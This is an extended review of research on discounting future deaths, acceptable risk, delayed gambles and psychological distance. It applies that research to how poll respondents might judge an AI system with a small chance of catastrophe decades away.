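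That doesn't prove that 80% of people give the three generations equal weight. Choice questions can create discounting, but this question may have hidden it by bringing fairness to mind. People may want to share out a benefit even when they care more about some of the recipients. Suppose someone's concern for each generation grows with the square root of the number of lives saved in it, and she gives her children's generation half the weight of her own and her grandchildren's a quarter. Saving 300 people in her own generation scores 17.3, while saving 100 in each generation scores 10 + 5 + 2.5, or 17.5, so she chooses equal shares despite discounting heavily.

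### The British survey

Graham and colleagues used a much larger sample, nearly 10,000 British adults interviewed face to face between 2013 and 2015. One set of questions was about health policies that would each save six million lives, and another was about policies to prevent disastrous floods. The health question had two versions, which differed only in Policy C:

| Policy | Lives saved in own, children's and grandchildren's generations (millions) | Chosen by |
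| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 13% in the first version, 23% in the second |
| B | 0, 3, 3 | 26% in the first version, 22% in the second |
| C, first version | 2, 2, 2 | 54% |
| C, second version | 1, 2, 3 | 51% |

The remaining respondents had no preference. For floods too, a minority of people (about three in ten) chose the policy that most favoured their own generation.

These answers are very hard to reconcile with the American medians. If a generation is 30 years and k = 0.2, one life now is worth seven in 30 years or 13 in 60 years. Policy A would then be worth about 3.4 million lives today and Policy B only 0.7 million, yet in the first version twice as many people chose B as chose A.

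Part of the explanation may be that the British question was hardly about when deaths would occur. All the policies would start the next year and run for 30 years, and many members of the "children's generation" were already alive. A 55-year-old who favoured that generation may have been choosing to save younger people rather than people living later. The American surveys suggest that the preference for saving younger people is strong. When Cropper and colleagues asked about curing diseases that kill people of different ages, the median respondent valued saving one 20-year-old as much as saving about seven 60-year-olds.

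Some of the apparent concern for future generations may come from the set of options people were given. Graham and colleagues worried that people were choosing Policy C's equal shares merely because they looked fair, so in the second version they changed C to give three times as much to grandchildren as to the respondent's own generation. The proportion choosing C barely changed, from 54% to 51%. In both versions, C saved fewer of the respondent's own generation than A and more than B, and people often pick a compromise when one is available. A preference for compromise can't explain why more than a fifth chose B, which would save nobody in their own generation.

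People also seem to mind environmental inequality between regions more than between periods. Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, asked people to judge projects that would benefit places or periods with different environmental quality. Based on the average answers, an improvement counted about 7.5 times as much in a region with half the environmental quality of another. Between a worse present and a better future, the same twofold gap made an improvement in the present count only about 2.6 times as much.

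A poll that dates an AI catastrophe "in forty years" is closer to the American question than to the British one, because it gives a delay, leaves the victims anonymous, and encourages respondents to think that somebody will solve the problem first. The British results suggest that if the poll said "in your grandchildren's lifetime" instead, the later date would raise acceptance much less, and might even lower it.

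Naming the hazard may affect people's answers more than either wording does. In written pretests, Cropper and colleagues described real clean-up methods, such as incinerating hazardous waste. The share of people choosing the later programme then didn't rise with the number of lives it saved, because their answers depended mostly on whether they disliked incineration. The researchers got orderly results only after they made the programmes abstract. Respondents would presumably feel at least as strongly about AI as about incinerators.

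### From thousands of deaths to the end of humanity

Even the six million lives in the British question are less than a thousandth of humanity. The choice of discounting formula can matter enormously at the scale of extinction. Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, quote two critics who point out that, at 5% a year, a billion deaths in 500 years count for less than one death today. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2, those deaths would count the same as 9.9 million deaths today. But Sunstein and Rowell defend discounting because, they argue, regulators discount only the money people would pay to reduce a risk. They treat duties to future generations as a separate question.

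Over forty years the formulas give much closer results. For a 1% chance of five billion deaths, hyperbolic discounting reduces the expected loss from 50 million lives to the equivalent of 5.6 million deaths today, and a constant rate of 7.4% a year reduces it to about 2.8 million. A disaster of either size would still be one of the worst in history. If someone rejects the 1% system when the catastrophe is three years away but readily accepts it when it is forty years away, discounting at these rates could explain her answer only if she thought the benefits were worth millions of lives. More likely, she doubts the catastrophe will happen, or she isn't multiplying the probability by five billion deaths.

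Some evidence suggests that people don't respond to numbers in this way. The share of Washington respondents who chose the present did not fall when the number of later lives rose fifteenfold. But Guyse and colleagues found that ratings differed between outcomes of 24 and 600 lives, and people discount larger sums of money less than smaller ones. Nobody can confidently extrapolate from 600 lives to five billion.

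Extinction also differs in kind from a very large number of deaths, because it prevents all later generations from existing. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied whether people take this into account. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked extinction as the worst outcome. But fewer than a quarter said the difference between losing 80% and losing everyone was bigger than the difference between no catastrophe and losing 80%. The rest were apparently thinking mainly about the people who would die.

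Participants answered differently when the researchers drew attention to the future. About half saw the final step to extinction as the bigger loss when reminded of its long-term consequences, and about three-quarters did when told that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. Nearly half took this view when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, which suggests that vivid deaths normally distract people from the lost future.

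People who judge extinction by its death toll may treat a catastrophe in forty years like any other set of distant deaths. If so, the surveys of life-saving programmes are the best available guide to their views. The date should matter much less to people who think about the lost future, because if humanity could otherwise survive for a million years, extinction in 2067 would destroy almost exactly as much as extinction in 2030. Mentioning future generations in a poll might therefore make the risk less acceptable at both dates and shrink the difference in acceptability between them.

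Someone with no time preference still has a reason to prefer a later catastrophe, because people get to live longer before it happens. This reason doesn't apply to the pollution question, since Programmes A and B save different people. A respondent who is 60 in 2027 could live out her natural life before a catastrophe in 2067, though her grandchildren could not. She might therefore accept a higher risk of catastrophe in 2067 than in 2027 without giving the later deaths less weight.

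## Delay and the risks people accept from technologies and gambles

In the surveys of life-saving programmes, people chose which deaths to prevent but were not asked whether the polluting factories should be running at all. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues came closer to that question by asking about acceptable risk. They gave 76 people, who were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their husbands, a list of 30 activities and technologies ranging from bicycles to nuclear power. For each one, participants said how much safer it would have to become, if at all, for its risk to be acceptable.

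Participants also rated each item on nine qualities, including how soon the harm occurs. In this approach, which psychologists call the psychometric paradigm, people give many hazards numerical ratings, and researchers look for the qualities that go with high perceived risk or a demand for more safety.

### How people rated acceptable risk

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Some participants first judged how much each item benefits society, and the others judged the risk of dying from it. Both groups gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item with a risk score of 20 seemed twice as risky as the safest one.

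Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high, or low enough to be allowed to rise. The instructions defined a risk as acceptable if making the activity safer would not be worth the cost. Participants who found a risk too high said how many times safer the activity would have to be. The acceptable level is the perceived risk divided by this number. For example, motor vehicles had a perceived risk of 50, and the group that had judged risks wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 6.3.

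Finally, participants rated each risk on the nine qualities, using seven-point scales. Besides timing, the qualities were whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how well they understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much control people have over it, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, how much dread it arouses and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. The timing scale ran from 1 for immediate death or injury to 7 for delayed death or injury. Handguns scored 1.8 and X-rays 5.7.

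This comes much closer to measuring risk acceptance than most AI surveys do, but the questions didn't state a probability, so each participant judged skiing, for example, by her own idea of how dangerous it is. The timing scale also covers only the delay between exposure and harm, because all 30 items were already in use.

### What slow-acting hazards have in common

The delay before a hazard caused harm was barely related to how risky people thought it was. In the early 1980s, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein re-examined ratings of the same 30 hazards by 95 laypeople in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Delay had a correlation of only 0.09 with perceived risk, compared with 0.68 for dread and 0.71 for the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal.

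Those figures compare one hazard with another. The researchers also compared different people's ratings of the same hazard. Participants who thought nuclear power killed slowly did not tend to think it was riskier than others did (r = −0.01), and the average correlation across all 30 hazards was 0.04. Slovic and colleagues warn that careless answers and a lack of disagreement keep such correlations low, but the average correlation between perceived risk and the likelihood of a fatal outcome was still 0.26.

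Slow hazards should have seemed less risky if people discounted later deaths in these judgments, and riskier if delay itself frightened them. Either both effects were absent or they roughly cancelled out.

Delay matters more as part of a group of qualities that tend to occur together than on its own. Factor analysis is a statistical method that combines ratings that rise and fall together into a single score, called a factor. In the 1978 data, risks with delayed harm also tended to be rated as new, poorly understood and involuntary. Later studies named the two main factors "dread risk" and "unknown risk", the same two dimensions that Loewenstein and colleagues describe. Delayed effects are part of unknown risk. The link between delay and the unknown factor looked slightly stronger in 2013 than in 1978 (0.83 against 0.70, on a scale that works like a correlation), though both samples were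 too small for a proper comparison.

In the 2013 ratings, the more delayed a hazard's effects were, the less participants thought the people exposed to it understood the risk (r = 0.77). Smoking was an exception. Participants rated its harm as among the most delayed on the list, yet they thought smokers understood their risk about as well as mountain climbers did. Delay had almost no relation to how much control participants thought people had over a risk (r = −0.13). Perceived control was related to dread instead.

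In the 2013 study, people accepted less risk from hazards that seemed unknown, but they also thought those hazards were less risky. Each extra point on the unknown factor went with an acceptable risk level 3.15 points lower, from an average of 24.2, and a perceived risk level 4.48 points lower, from an average of 35.3. Both falls are about 13%, so people weren't demanding proportionately larger cuts in the risks of unknown hazards. They had a lower acceptable level for X-rays than for handguns mainly because they thought X-rays were much less dangerous.

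The table gives some of the answers. The delay ratings are averages across all participants, while the other three columns come only from the group that judged risks. Because of rounding, the last column doesn't exactly match the two before it.

| Item | Delay of harm (1 to 7) | Perceived risk | Times safer it would have to be | Acceptable level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handguns | 1.8 | 77 | 1.1 | 67.7 |
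| Skiing | 2.1 | 29 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.2 | 50 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Nuclear power | 4.4 | 64 | 2.5 | 25.5 |
| Smoking | 5.5 | 56 | 1.0 | 59.0 |
| X-rays | 5.7 | 20 | 0.8 | 24.1 |

Some of these figures are hard to believe. Participants apparently wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but were content with the risks of handguns and smoking. They may have tired during the task, which took about 90 minutes and paid $3, or the published figures may contain an error. In 1978, people tended to want the largest risk reductions for the hazards they considered riskiest (r = 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups), which makes more sense, but in 2013 that relationship was weak and not statistically significant.

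In the 2013 study's averages for all 30 items, delay has a correlation of about −0.26 with the logarithm of the safety improvement people wanted. This would suggest that people tolerate slow hazards slightly more, but with only 30 items the correlation could easily be due to chance. The study is better evidence about which qualities people associate with each other than about which risks they accept.

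Unknown hazards may also lose public acceptance suddenly. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine an accident that killed one or two people, and to rate how far it would serve as a warning that similar or worse accidents might follow. These ratings correlated at 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.58 with dread. The researchers cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, which caused no immediate deaths but led to stricter regulation and less use of reactors around the world. If a technology's harms are slow to appear, people could likewise accept it for years and then turn against it after a small accident. In that case, a poll taken before the accident would overstate how much risk people were prepared to accept.

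None of the 30 hazards on the list was both slow to cause harm and capable of killing most of humanity, and this gap matters a great deal for AI. Nuclear power probably comes closest, and its waste could harm people very far in the future. In 2013, participants tended to consider hazards with delayed effects, such as X-rays and food colouring, less deadly (r = −0.62).

### Nuclear waste and environmental damage

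Spent nuclear fuel contains plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. The hyperbola that fitted the American answers about saving lives, with k = 0.2, gives a death 10,000 years from now about 1/2,000 the weight of a death today. Someone who discounted deaths this way would hardly care about a leak in the distant future.

Many people care about harms in the distant future. Svenson and Karlsson (1989), in *Decision‐Making, Time Horizons, and Risk in the Very Long‐Term Perspective*, asked engineering students, retired people, nuclear fuel experts and others how far ahead decision-makers should plan and how much weight later harms deserve. Opinions differed widely between groups and between kinds of activity, and some people discounted later harms much faster than others. But in every group, a substantial proportion gave harms from nuclear waste the same weight however late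 they came.

Svenson and Karlsson also asked how the time until a bad outcome affected the probability of it that people would accept, which is almost exactly what a pollster would want to ask about an AI catastrophe. But many participants used probabilities incoherently, which the researchers took as a sign of how hard it is to communicate small probabilities over long periods. The pollster in the opening example gives respondents an easier task, because each reads about one date and one probability and answers yes or no, but some may still not understand what a 1% chance means.

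Nuclear waste resembles an AI catastrophe more than skiing does, because both impose risks on people who never agreed to them. However, a leak in 10,000 years would harm strangers, while an AI catastrophe in 2067 would kill respondents' children. If people refuse to discount harm even to strangers that far in the future, they might be at least as reluctant to discount harm to their families. But people may find it easy to say that a leak in 10,000 years matters as much as a leak today, because they give up nothing by saying so.

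In some studies, people are similarly reluctant to discount other environmental risks. *Consequences, morality, and time in environmental risk evaluation* (2005) found only weak evidence of discounting and attributed this to the strong moral component of environmental risks. Hendrickx and Nicolaij had already pointed to ethical concerns in 2004 as a reason many people discount environmental risks little or not at all. A 2007 review by Gattig and Hendrickx suggested that people discount environmental risks less than they discount other things.

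Another possible explanation is that pollution is a loss, and people discount losses less than gains whatever they are about. *Discounting future green* supports this. In three studies, participants chose whether imaginary gains and losses would come immediately or after a delay of one or ten years. The gains and losses involved money, the environment or health. People discounted gains more than losses in all three areas, and their discount rates for money and for the environment did not differ significantly. They discounted health losses least of all.

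The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI. If the moral explanation is right, the date should matter least to people who think that gambling with humanity is wrong, and a pollster could reduce its effect on everyone else by reminding them that the victims would have no say. If people instead discount losses slowly, that reminder should have little effect. The effect of the date would then depend more on whether respondents were thinking about the deaths or about the benefits they would miss. The findings on health suggest that delay would reduce the weight people give to deaths less than the weight they give to money. However, ten years is short compared with forty, and the choices were hypothetical.

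Not all the evidence points to weak discounting. Psychologists asked 224 first-year students how concerned they would be about air pollution affecting their own garden and drinking water after delays of between one month and 80 years. Their concern fell with delay, and a type of hyperbola described the decline best. But low concern doesn't imply acceptance, since a student who is barely concerned about pollution in 80 years might still say that a factory has no right to cause it.

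*The role of risk tolerance in the publics’ health risk perception* compares tolerance of two real hazards, climate change and foodborne illness. According to this online survey, the difference in when these hazards occur creates uncertainty, which leads people to tolerate them differently and affects how they look for and share information. This is weak evidence about delay, because the hazards also differ in many other ways, such as how easily a person can avoid them.

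### Gambles that pay out later

Experiments with lotteries have a big advantage over these surveys because researchers can change the date and keep everything else the same. But postponing a lottery postpones all its possible outcomes together. For a technology, that would be a longer arrival time with no change in the lag.

In several experiments, people chose a different lottery when the date changed. None of the three discounting formulas predicts this when all the outcomes are gains, because each formula then reduces every outcome by the same percentage.

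A 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 both pay $9 on average. Psychologists call the first kind of bet a P-bet, for its high probability, and the second a $-bet, for its large prize. In 2002 Michael Sagristano, Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman asked people about bets of both kinds, to be played either the same day or two months later. People leaned towards good odds for the same day and big prizes for the later date, as the researchers had predicted from construal level theory.

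*Temporal Distance Reduces the Attractiveness of P-bets Compared to $-bets* confirmed the shift with real choices and substantial sums. The shift appeared even though each participant faced only one date, as poll respondents would.

Many people do not accept more risk when the outcome is delayed. In *Risk tolerance in the present and the future*, Noussair and Wu (2006) compared lotteries settled and paid out immediately with lotteries settled and paid out later, and found that 38.6% of participants tolerated more risk when the lottery was in the future. The other three-fifths did not, so delay can clearly change average risk tolerance without changing most people's choices.

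A person might switch to the $-bet, which offers a larger prize at lower odds, because she values a distant prize more or because low odds discourage her less when they are distant, and her choice alone doesn't show which. Mohammed Abdellaoui, Enrico Diecidue and Ayse Öncüler separated the two explanations in 2011 by estimating how each participant valued money and weighted probabilities in lotteries at different dates. Participants tolerated more risk in lotteries set further in the future, and the weight they gave to probabilities changed while the value they put on money stayed nearly the same.

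One reason people may accept more risk when a lottery is delayed is that they doubt it will pay out. Suppose someone is choosing between a sure $100 and a 50% chance of a larger sum. If he distorts probabilities as in the example based on the Zurich students, he gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.43, so the larger sum has to be about $230 before he will gamble. Now suppose both options are in the future and he thinks there is a 10% chance that the experimenter will pay him nothing whichever he picks. The sure $100 becomes a 90% chance, with a weight of 0.72, and the gamble becomes a 45% chance, with a weight of 0.41. He will now gamble for about $177, because his doubt lowers the weight of the sure option more than the weight of the gamble.

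*Willingness to Pay to Reduce Future Risk* gives some support to this idea. Participants received cash and a risky lottery, and said how much they would pay to swap the lottery for a safe one. Some played immediately, and others had to wait eight or 25 weeks. The experimenters found present bias, meaning that people gave extra weight to an immediate risk. They also found it in sessions that used a fixed chance of stopping to imitate the possibility that a participant would never come back to play. So doubt could produce at least part of what looks like an effect of time.

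*Intertemporal choice under uncertainty*, a dissertation, reports that people were less averse to risk when outcomes came later, but also more impatient for gambles than for certain outcomes. The two findings are hard to explain together with a single way of valuing delayed gambles, because if a delay lowers the value of a gamble more than that of a sure sum, it should make the gamble relatively less attractive. People's answers may depend on whether a question draws their attention to the wait or to the odds. Answers also varied with the question when Shane Frederick compared ways of asking about lives.

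### Applying these results to AI

The lottery results are not enough to conclude that people will take more risks with a technology that arrives later, even if those people behave exactly like the man choosing between $100 and a gamble.

He was deciding whether to give up something safe for a chance of something better, and doubt that the outcomes would ever arrive made him more willing to gamble. The same doubt makes someone less willing to accept an AI system if she sees its benefits as nearly certain and the catastrophe as a 1% chance. Suppose the benefits and the catastrophe both lie in the future, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody will ever build the system. With the same weights, the benefits lose 28% of their weight, because they were certain and now are not. The catastrophe loses only about 2%, because it was already unlikely. The largest loss she would risk at a 1%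 chance therefore falls by about a quarter.

If delay just makes people more optimistic about odds of all kinds, she should become more willing instead. A third possibility is that she pays less attention to the odds and more to what is at stake, as the 2002 study suggests. She would then be weighing cheap medicine and enormous wealth against the death of nearly everyone, and it's not obvious that she would say yes. The direction of the effect depends on which explanation is right. Experiments with small lotteries can't settle that, because no experimenter can offer participants a 1% chance of ruin.

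People who play lotteries also choose to play, and this might matter more than any delay. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks and benefits of common industries and activities. As Slovic and colleagues recount, he concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. His method assumed that society had found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, and later studies gave a larger role to control, familiarity and the potential for catastrophe. But even if the true factor were only ten, a risk that seemed fine in a lottery could be unacceptable in an AI system that someone else had decided to build. Tolerance might still change with delay in the same way for AI as for lotteries, but this is a guess.

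Trial and error can't establish an acceptable level of extinction risk either. People who rated motor vehicles knew roughly how many crashes there are, and if they turned out to have accepted too much risk, the government could lower the speed limit. If people accept a 1% chance of extinction and the catastrophe happens, they can't correct their choice afterward. A long lag before the catastrophe might let them correct it if there were warning signs, but then the lag would also change the probability of extinction.

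The questionnaires may also have prompted some of the concerns they measured. Slovic and colleagues mention a study in which Timothy Earle and Michael Lindell asked open-ended questions about hazardous industrial plants. Nobody brought up future generations, although people express concern for them when a rating scale includes them. A pollster who first asks how delayed an AI catastrophe would be, and then whether the risk is acceptable, might therefore lead people to connect the two when they otherwise wouldn't have.

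More than forty years ago, Slovic and colleagues proposed a better method. Participants would judge invented hazards instead of rating real ones, whose qualities tend to occur together. The researchers could then vary each quality independently, separating delay from newness and poor understanding, and ask directly whether the risk was acceptable. They recognized that the descriptions would be abstract and that some combinations of qualities might not exist in reality. An AI example of such a combination would be a system that its designers understand perfectly but that still has a 1% chance of killing most people in forty years. Respondents might reasonably wonder why the designers hadn't removed the risk.

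## Psychological distance and attempts to make a far-off harm feel near

Changing "three years" to "forty years" in a survey question moves the date of a catastrophe but may not change how far away it feels. Psychologists call this feeling psychological distance, and it depends on place, social connection and likelihood as well as time. A mother may feel that 2067 is close because her daughter will be 45 that year. Another respondent may find even 2030 remote because he can't picture an AI system hurting anyone he knows.

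Climate campaigners have long tried to make climate change feel closer, a tactic known as proximising, because they expect people to do more about a harm that feels close. If they are right, people should also be less willing to accept an AI catastrophe that feels close. But research in this area mostly measures how people think or whether they support action, not which risks they accept.

### How distance might change judgment

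The best-known explanation of why distance matters is construal level theory. Trope and Liberman (2010) argue in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* that people think more abstractly about things further from their direct experience, and that this changes their judgments. Under this theory, a respondent who reads that an AI system will fail in three years would think about details, such as which company runs it, who could switch it off and where her children will be. If she reads "forty years", she would think more about what the system is for and about human extinction in general.

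It is less clear which version she should find more acceptable. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, explain that under the theory, concrete information such as costs and benefits should matter more when an issue feels close, and broad values such as political ideology should matter more when it feels distant. Someone who believes in technological progress might then accept the system more readily if the harm is forty years away, while someone who thinks nobody should gamble with humanity might reject it more firmly, so average acceptance could stay the same. Keller and colleagues also note that the theory doesn't necessarily predict more action on an issue that feels closer, although people often cite it to support proximising.

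The evidence on moral judgment is inconsistent. Tal Eyal, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope found in 2008 that people judged right and wrong acts more extremely when the acts were further in the future. Gong and Medin got the opposite result in 2012, and Žeželj and Jokić found no reliable difference in 2014.

### The 1998 experiment and its replication

The idea that distance makes people think more abstractly has had a much larger test. In 1998, Liberman and Trope gave 32 people a list of 19 everyday activities and asked them to choose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The first describes how a person does it and the second describes why, which the researchers treated as more abstract. Some participants imagined doing the activities tomorrow and others next year. Each person's score was the number of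 abstract descriptions they chose.

The "next year" group scored much higher, by 0.92 standard deviations. But the study had so few participants that the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) was wide, from 0.18 to 1.66.

In April 2026, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al.) reported a replication by 78 laboratories with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, 2,941 of whom repeated the 1998 experiment. On average, people chose 9.09 abstract descriptions for tomorrow and 9.41 for next year, an effect size of 0.08 (confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16). At that size, a random person in the "next year" group would outscore one in the "tomorrow" group about 52% of the time, compared with about 74% if the original estimate were right.

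The other participants took part in experiments on the other kinds of distance. Thinking about a distant city or an unlikely event made almost no difference. In the social distance experiment, participants chose fewer abstract descriptions for the actions of someone unlike themselves than for those of someone similar (an effect of −0.27), the opposite of what the theory predicts.

This odd result exposed a flaw in the questionnaire. Calderon and colleagues had other people rate the descriptions and found that the abstract ones tended to sound nicer. Participants seem to have chosen kinder descriptions for people like themselves, which made their thinking look more abstract. Once the researchers corrected for this, the effect of social distance disappeared, while the effect of time rose only from 0.08 to 0.12.

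Defenders of the theory have replied. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, criticises the replication for including inattentive participants and non-native speakers, and for using poor translations and weak or confusing descriptions of distance. It also presents a new study and a reanalysis of some of the data, both of which found an effect of time. Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises design and measurement problems, but proposes revising theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures.

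Inattention was common in the experiment on time, where about 21% of participants could not identify the date they had just imagined. But when Calderon and colleagues excluded them, the estimate stayed at 0.08, and the confidence interval now included zero.

The complaint about weak descriptions is less convincing for time. People rated "next year" as feeling nearly one standard deviation further away than "tomorrow", and laboratories where this gap was bigger did not find bigger effects on abstraction. The commentary objects that these ratings did not check the actual manipulations, and it is true that the raters had taken part in one of the other experiments and judged a short description of the date instead of the full task. Still, it would be surprising if "next year" had felt no further away than "tomorrow" to the people who did the full task. Questionnaire scores also rose by 1.42 standard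 deviations when researchers directly asked people to think more abstractly, so the questionnaire can detect abstract thinking.

The theory found more support in a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers fixed their analysis in advance. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood had 485 students spend a minute imagining their lives either one day or one year later. Those who imagined the later date chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.60 for the others. The effect was 0.28, with a confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.46. That interval overlaps with the multi-lab one, so a true effect slightly above 0.1 would fit both experiments. Alternatively, spending a minute imagining the later date may have made it feel more real. Most people answering a poll would read "in forty years" and move on, which is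 closer to what happened in the multi-lab replication.

Earlier estimates were probably too high because the experiments were small. A researcher would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, but the typical experiment in this field had 70. With so few people, only a much larger effect reaches statistical significance, so if journals mainly publish significant results, the published effects will be exaggerated.

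A 2015 review by Courtney Soderberg and colleagues estimated the effect of time on abstraction at about 0.5. In a 2024 preprint, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the review's data with a method that corrects for publication bias, and estimated that psychological distance had an effect on abstraction close to zero. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the blog Replication Index, argues that this method can pull real effects towards zero, so the result doesn't prove that there is no effect. The blog is itself sceptical of the theory, and its 2022 post *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* had predicted that the multi-lab replication would find an effect below 0.2.

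The problems with construal level theory extend beyond one questionnaire. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract from the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, describes a replication of 20 randomly selected studies with 6,513 participants in total, 2.5 times as many as in the original studies. Nineteen of the 20 studies failed to replicate, and the average effect was smaller than r = 0.10, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The abstract is too short for readers to check the work, so it deserves less weight than the multi-lab replication, but the two agree.

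Dates may still affect decisions, but this evidence makes abstract thinking a poor explanation of any effect they have. Although the theory correctly predicted the result of the 2002 gambling study, for example, something else may have caused that result.

Even the original 1998 result would be hard to apply to the pollster's question about AI. In that experiment "next year" was the distant future, so three years and forty years would both count as distant. Nobody knows how much more abstractly people think about something forty years away than something three years away.

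### Making a harm feel nearer

Researchers can study felt distance without relying on construal level theory's claims about abstract thought. They can ask people how close something feels, then test whether that feeling affects their decisions.

Keller and colleagues reviewed 84 studies of how distant climate change feels. People often brought up distance without prompting. Residents of one flood-prone area sometimes deliberately distanced themselves from climate change to protect themselves from overwhelming thoughts. When children wrote questions about climate change for a panel of experts, they tended to place its present effects far away and its future effects closer to home. This pattern doesn't fit construal level theory's assumption that the different kinds of distance rise and fall together.

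*Temporal, but neither social nor hypothetical, distance maps onto spatial distance* also casts doubt on that assumption. In the five experiments it reports, people seemed to link physical distance with distance in time, but not with social distance or with how hypothetical something was. A catastrophe could therefore feel certain even if it felt far off, and a campaign that makes an AI catastrophe feel sooner won't necessarily make it feel more likely.

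People who feel that climate change is distant tend to do less about it. *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 correlational studies and found a correlation of r = −0.24 between felt distance and climate action. But across 34 experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer, the combined effect on action was only r = 0.03. If 40% of people supported a measure, an effect of that size would raise support to about 43%.

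*Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception, Attitude, Behavioral Intention* (2022) is a meta-analysis of experiments, many of them about health, that compared messages about the near and distant consequences of a behaviour. An anti-smoking message, for instance, might warn of breathlessness this month or lung cancer in thirty years. Messages about near consequences were slightly more persuasive overall (r = 0.07). They increased perceived risk and people's intentions, but the researchers found no effect on attitudes or actual behaviour.

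| Evidence | Outcome | Participants | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate, correlational | Climate action | 36,305 | −0.24 |
| Climate, experimental | Climate action | 57,855 | 0.03 |
| Near or distant consequences, experimental | Perceived risk | 977 | 0.10 |
| Near or distant consequences, experimental | Intentions | 5,888 | 0.07 |
| Near or distant consequences, experimental | Attitudes and behaviour | not given separately | no effect found |

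The signs in the table differ because the correlational studies measured how distant climate change felt, while the experiments tried to make harms feel closer. All the numerical results therefore agree in direction and differ only in size.

The gap between perceived risk and attitudes is probably the most useful finding for AI, because acceptance is more like an attitude than a perception of risk. A pollster who describes an AI catastrophe as three years away instead of forty might make it seem riskier without changing many people's minds about the system.

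The effect in her poll could be larger than the average in the meta-analysis, because near messages worked better when they used specific dates and when the participants weren't students. But near and distant consequences can differ in more than timing. Breathlessness is much milder than lung cancer, so comparing those two messages would mix the effect of timing with the effect of severity. The question about the 1% system would avoid this by keeping the harm the same.

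Researchers can also vary each kind of distance separately. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment in which 700 Republicans judged descriptions of natural disasters whose features varied independently. When a disaster affected people in their own social group, participants' attitudes towards climate change became 2 to 5 percentage points more favourable to action. More severe disasters also had an effect, but the date, location and probability generally made no significant difference.

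A trial in 63 countries, published in 2024, had similar results. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on about 59,000 people. Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change the most, but only by about 2%. Having people write a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, by about 3%. None of the methods made people put more effort into a tree-planting task.

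The letter writers thought about a person who would live later, and the Republicans responded to harm to people like themselves. Both results fit the British survey on saving lives in different generations. If a poll about AI mentions grandchildren, any drop in acceptance may therefore come from respondents thinking about those grandchildren rather than from the harm seeming closer in time.

### Why the correlation is larger than the experimental effect

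Political views and general concern could produce much of the correlation between how distant climate change feels and climate action. People who already worry about climate change read about it, notice its effects and support measures against it. It feels close to them partly because they care, so making it feel close to indifferent people might not make them care.

How researchers measure distance adds to the problem. According to Keller and colleagues, many surveys ask how likely climate impacts are, where and when they will happen, and who will suffer them, and more than half of the questionnaire studies combined several of these answers into one score. Someone who doubts that climate change is happening can therefore get a high distance score. That person will also tend to do little about climate change, but the reason is doubt, not a belief that the impacts are far in the future.

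This effect could account for the whole correlation of −0.24 that Langlais and colleagues found. Suppose doubt about climate change has a correlation of 0.5 with the distance score and −0.48 with climate action. These figures are invented, but they are not extreme. Even if distance itself had no effect on action, distance and action would still have a correlation of 0.5 × −0.48, or −0.24.

Some survey questions are also ambiguous. Keller and colleagues describe surveys that asked whether climate change would mostly affect places far away. A person who thinks it will affect her home and everywhere else has no good answer, although she feels close to the problem.

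Experiments may also underestimate how much felt distance matters. A survey measures a belief that someone may have held for years, whereas an experimenter tries to change it in a few minutes and often fails. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, tried to make climate change feel closer socially and in time, but felt distance responded inconsistently. An intervention that doesn't make a harm feel nearer can't show whether feeling nearer matters. Langlais and colleagues found larger effects when researchers tried to reduce several kinds of distance together, and their exploratory analyses suggested that the effect on personal intentions could exceed r = 0.10 under the best conditions.

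Climate campaigns may also have little psychological distance left to reduce. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed opinion polls and found that most people already think climate change is happening now and close by. They argue that policymakers have designed campaigns to correct a belief that most of the public doesn't hold.

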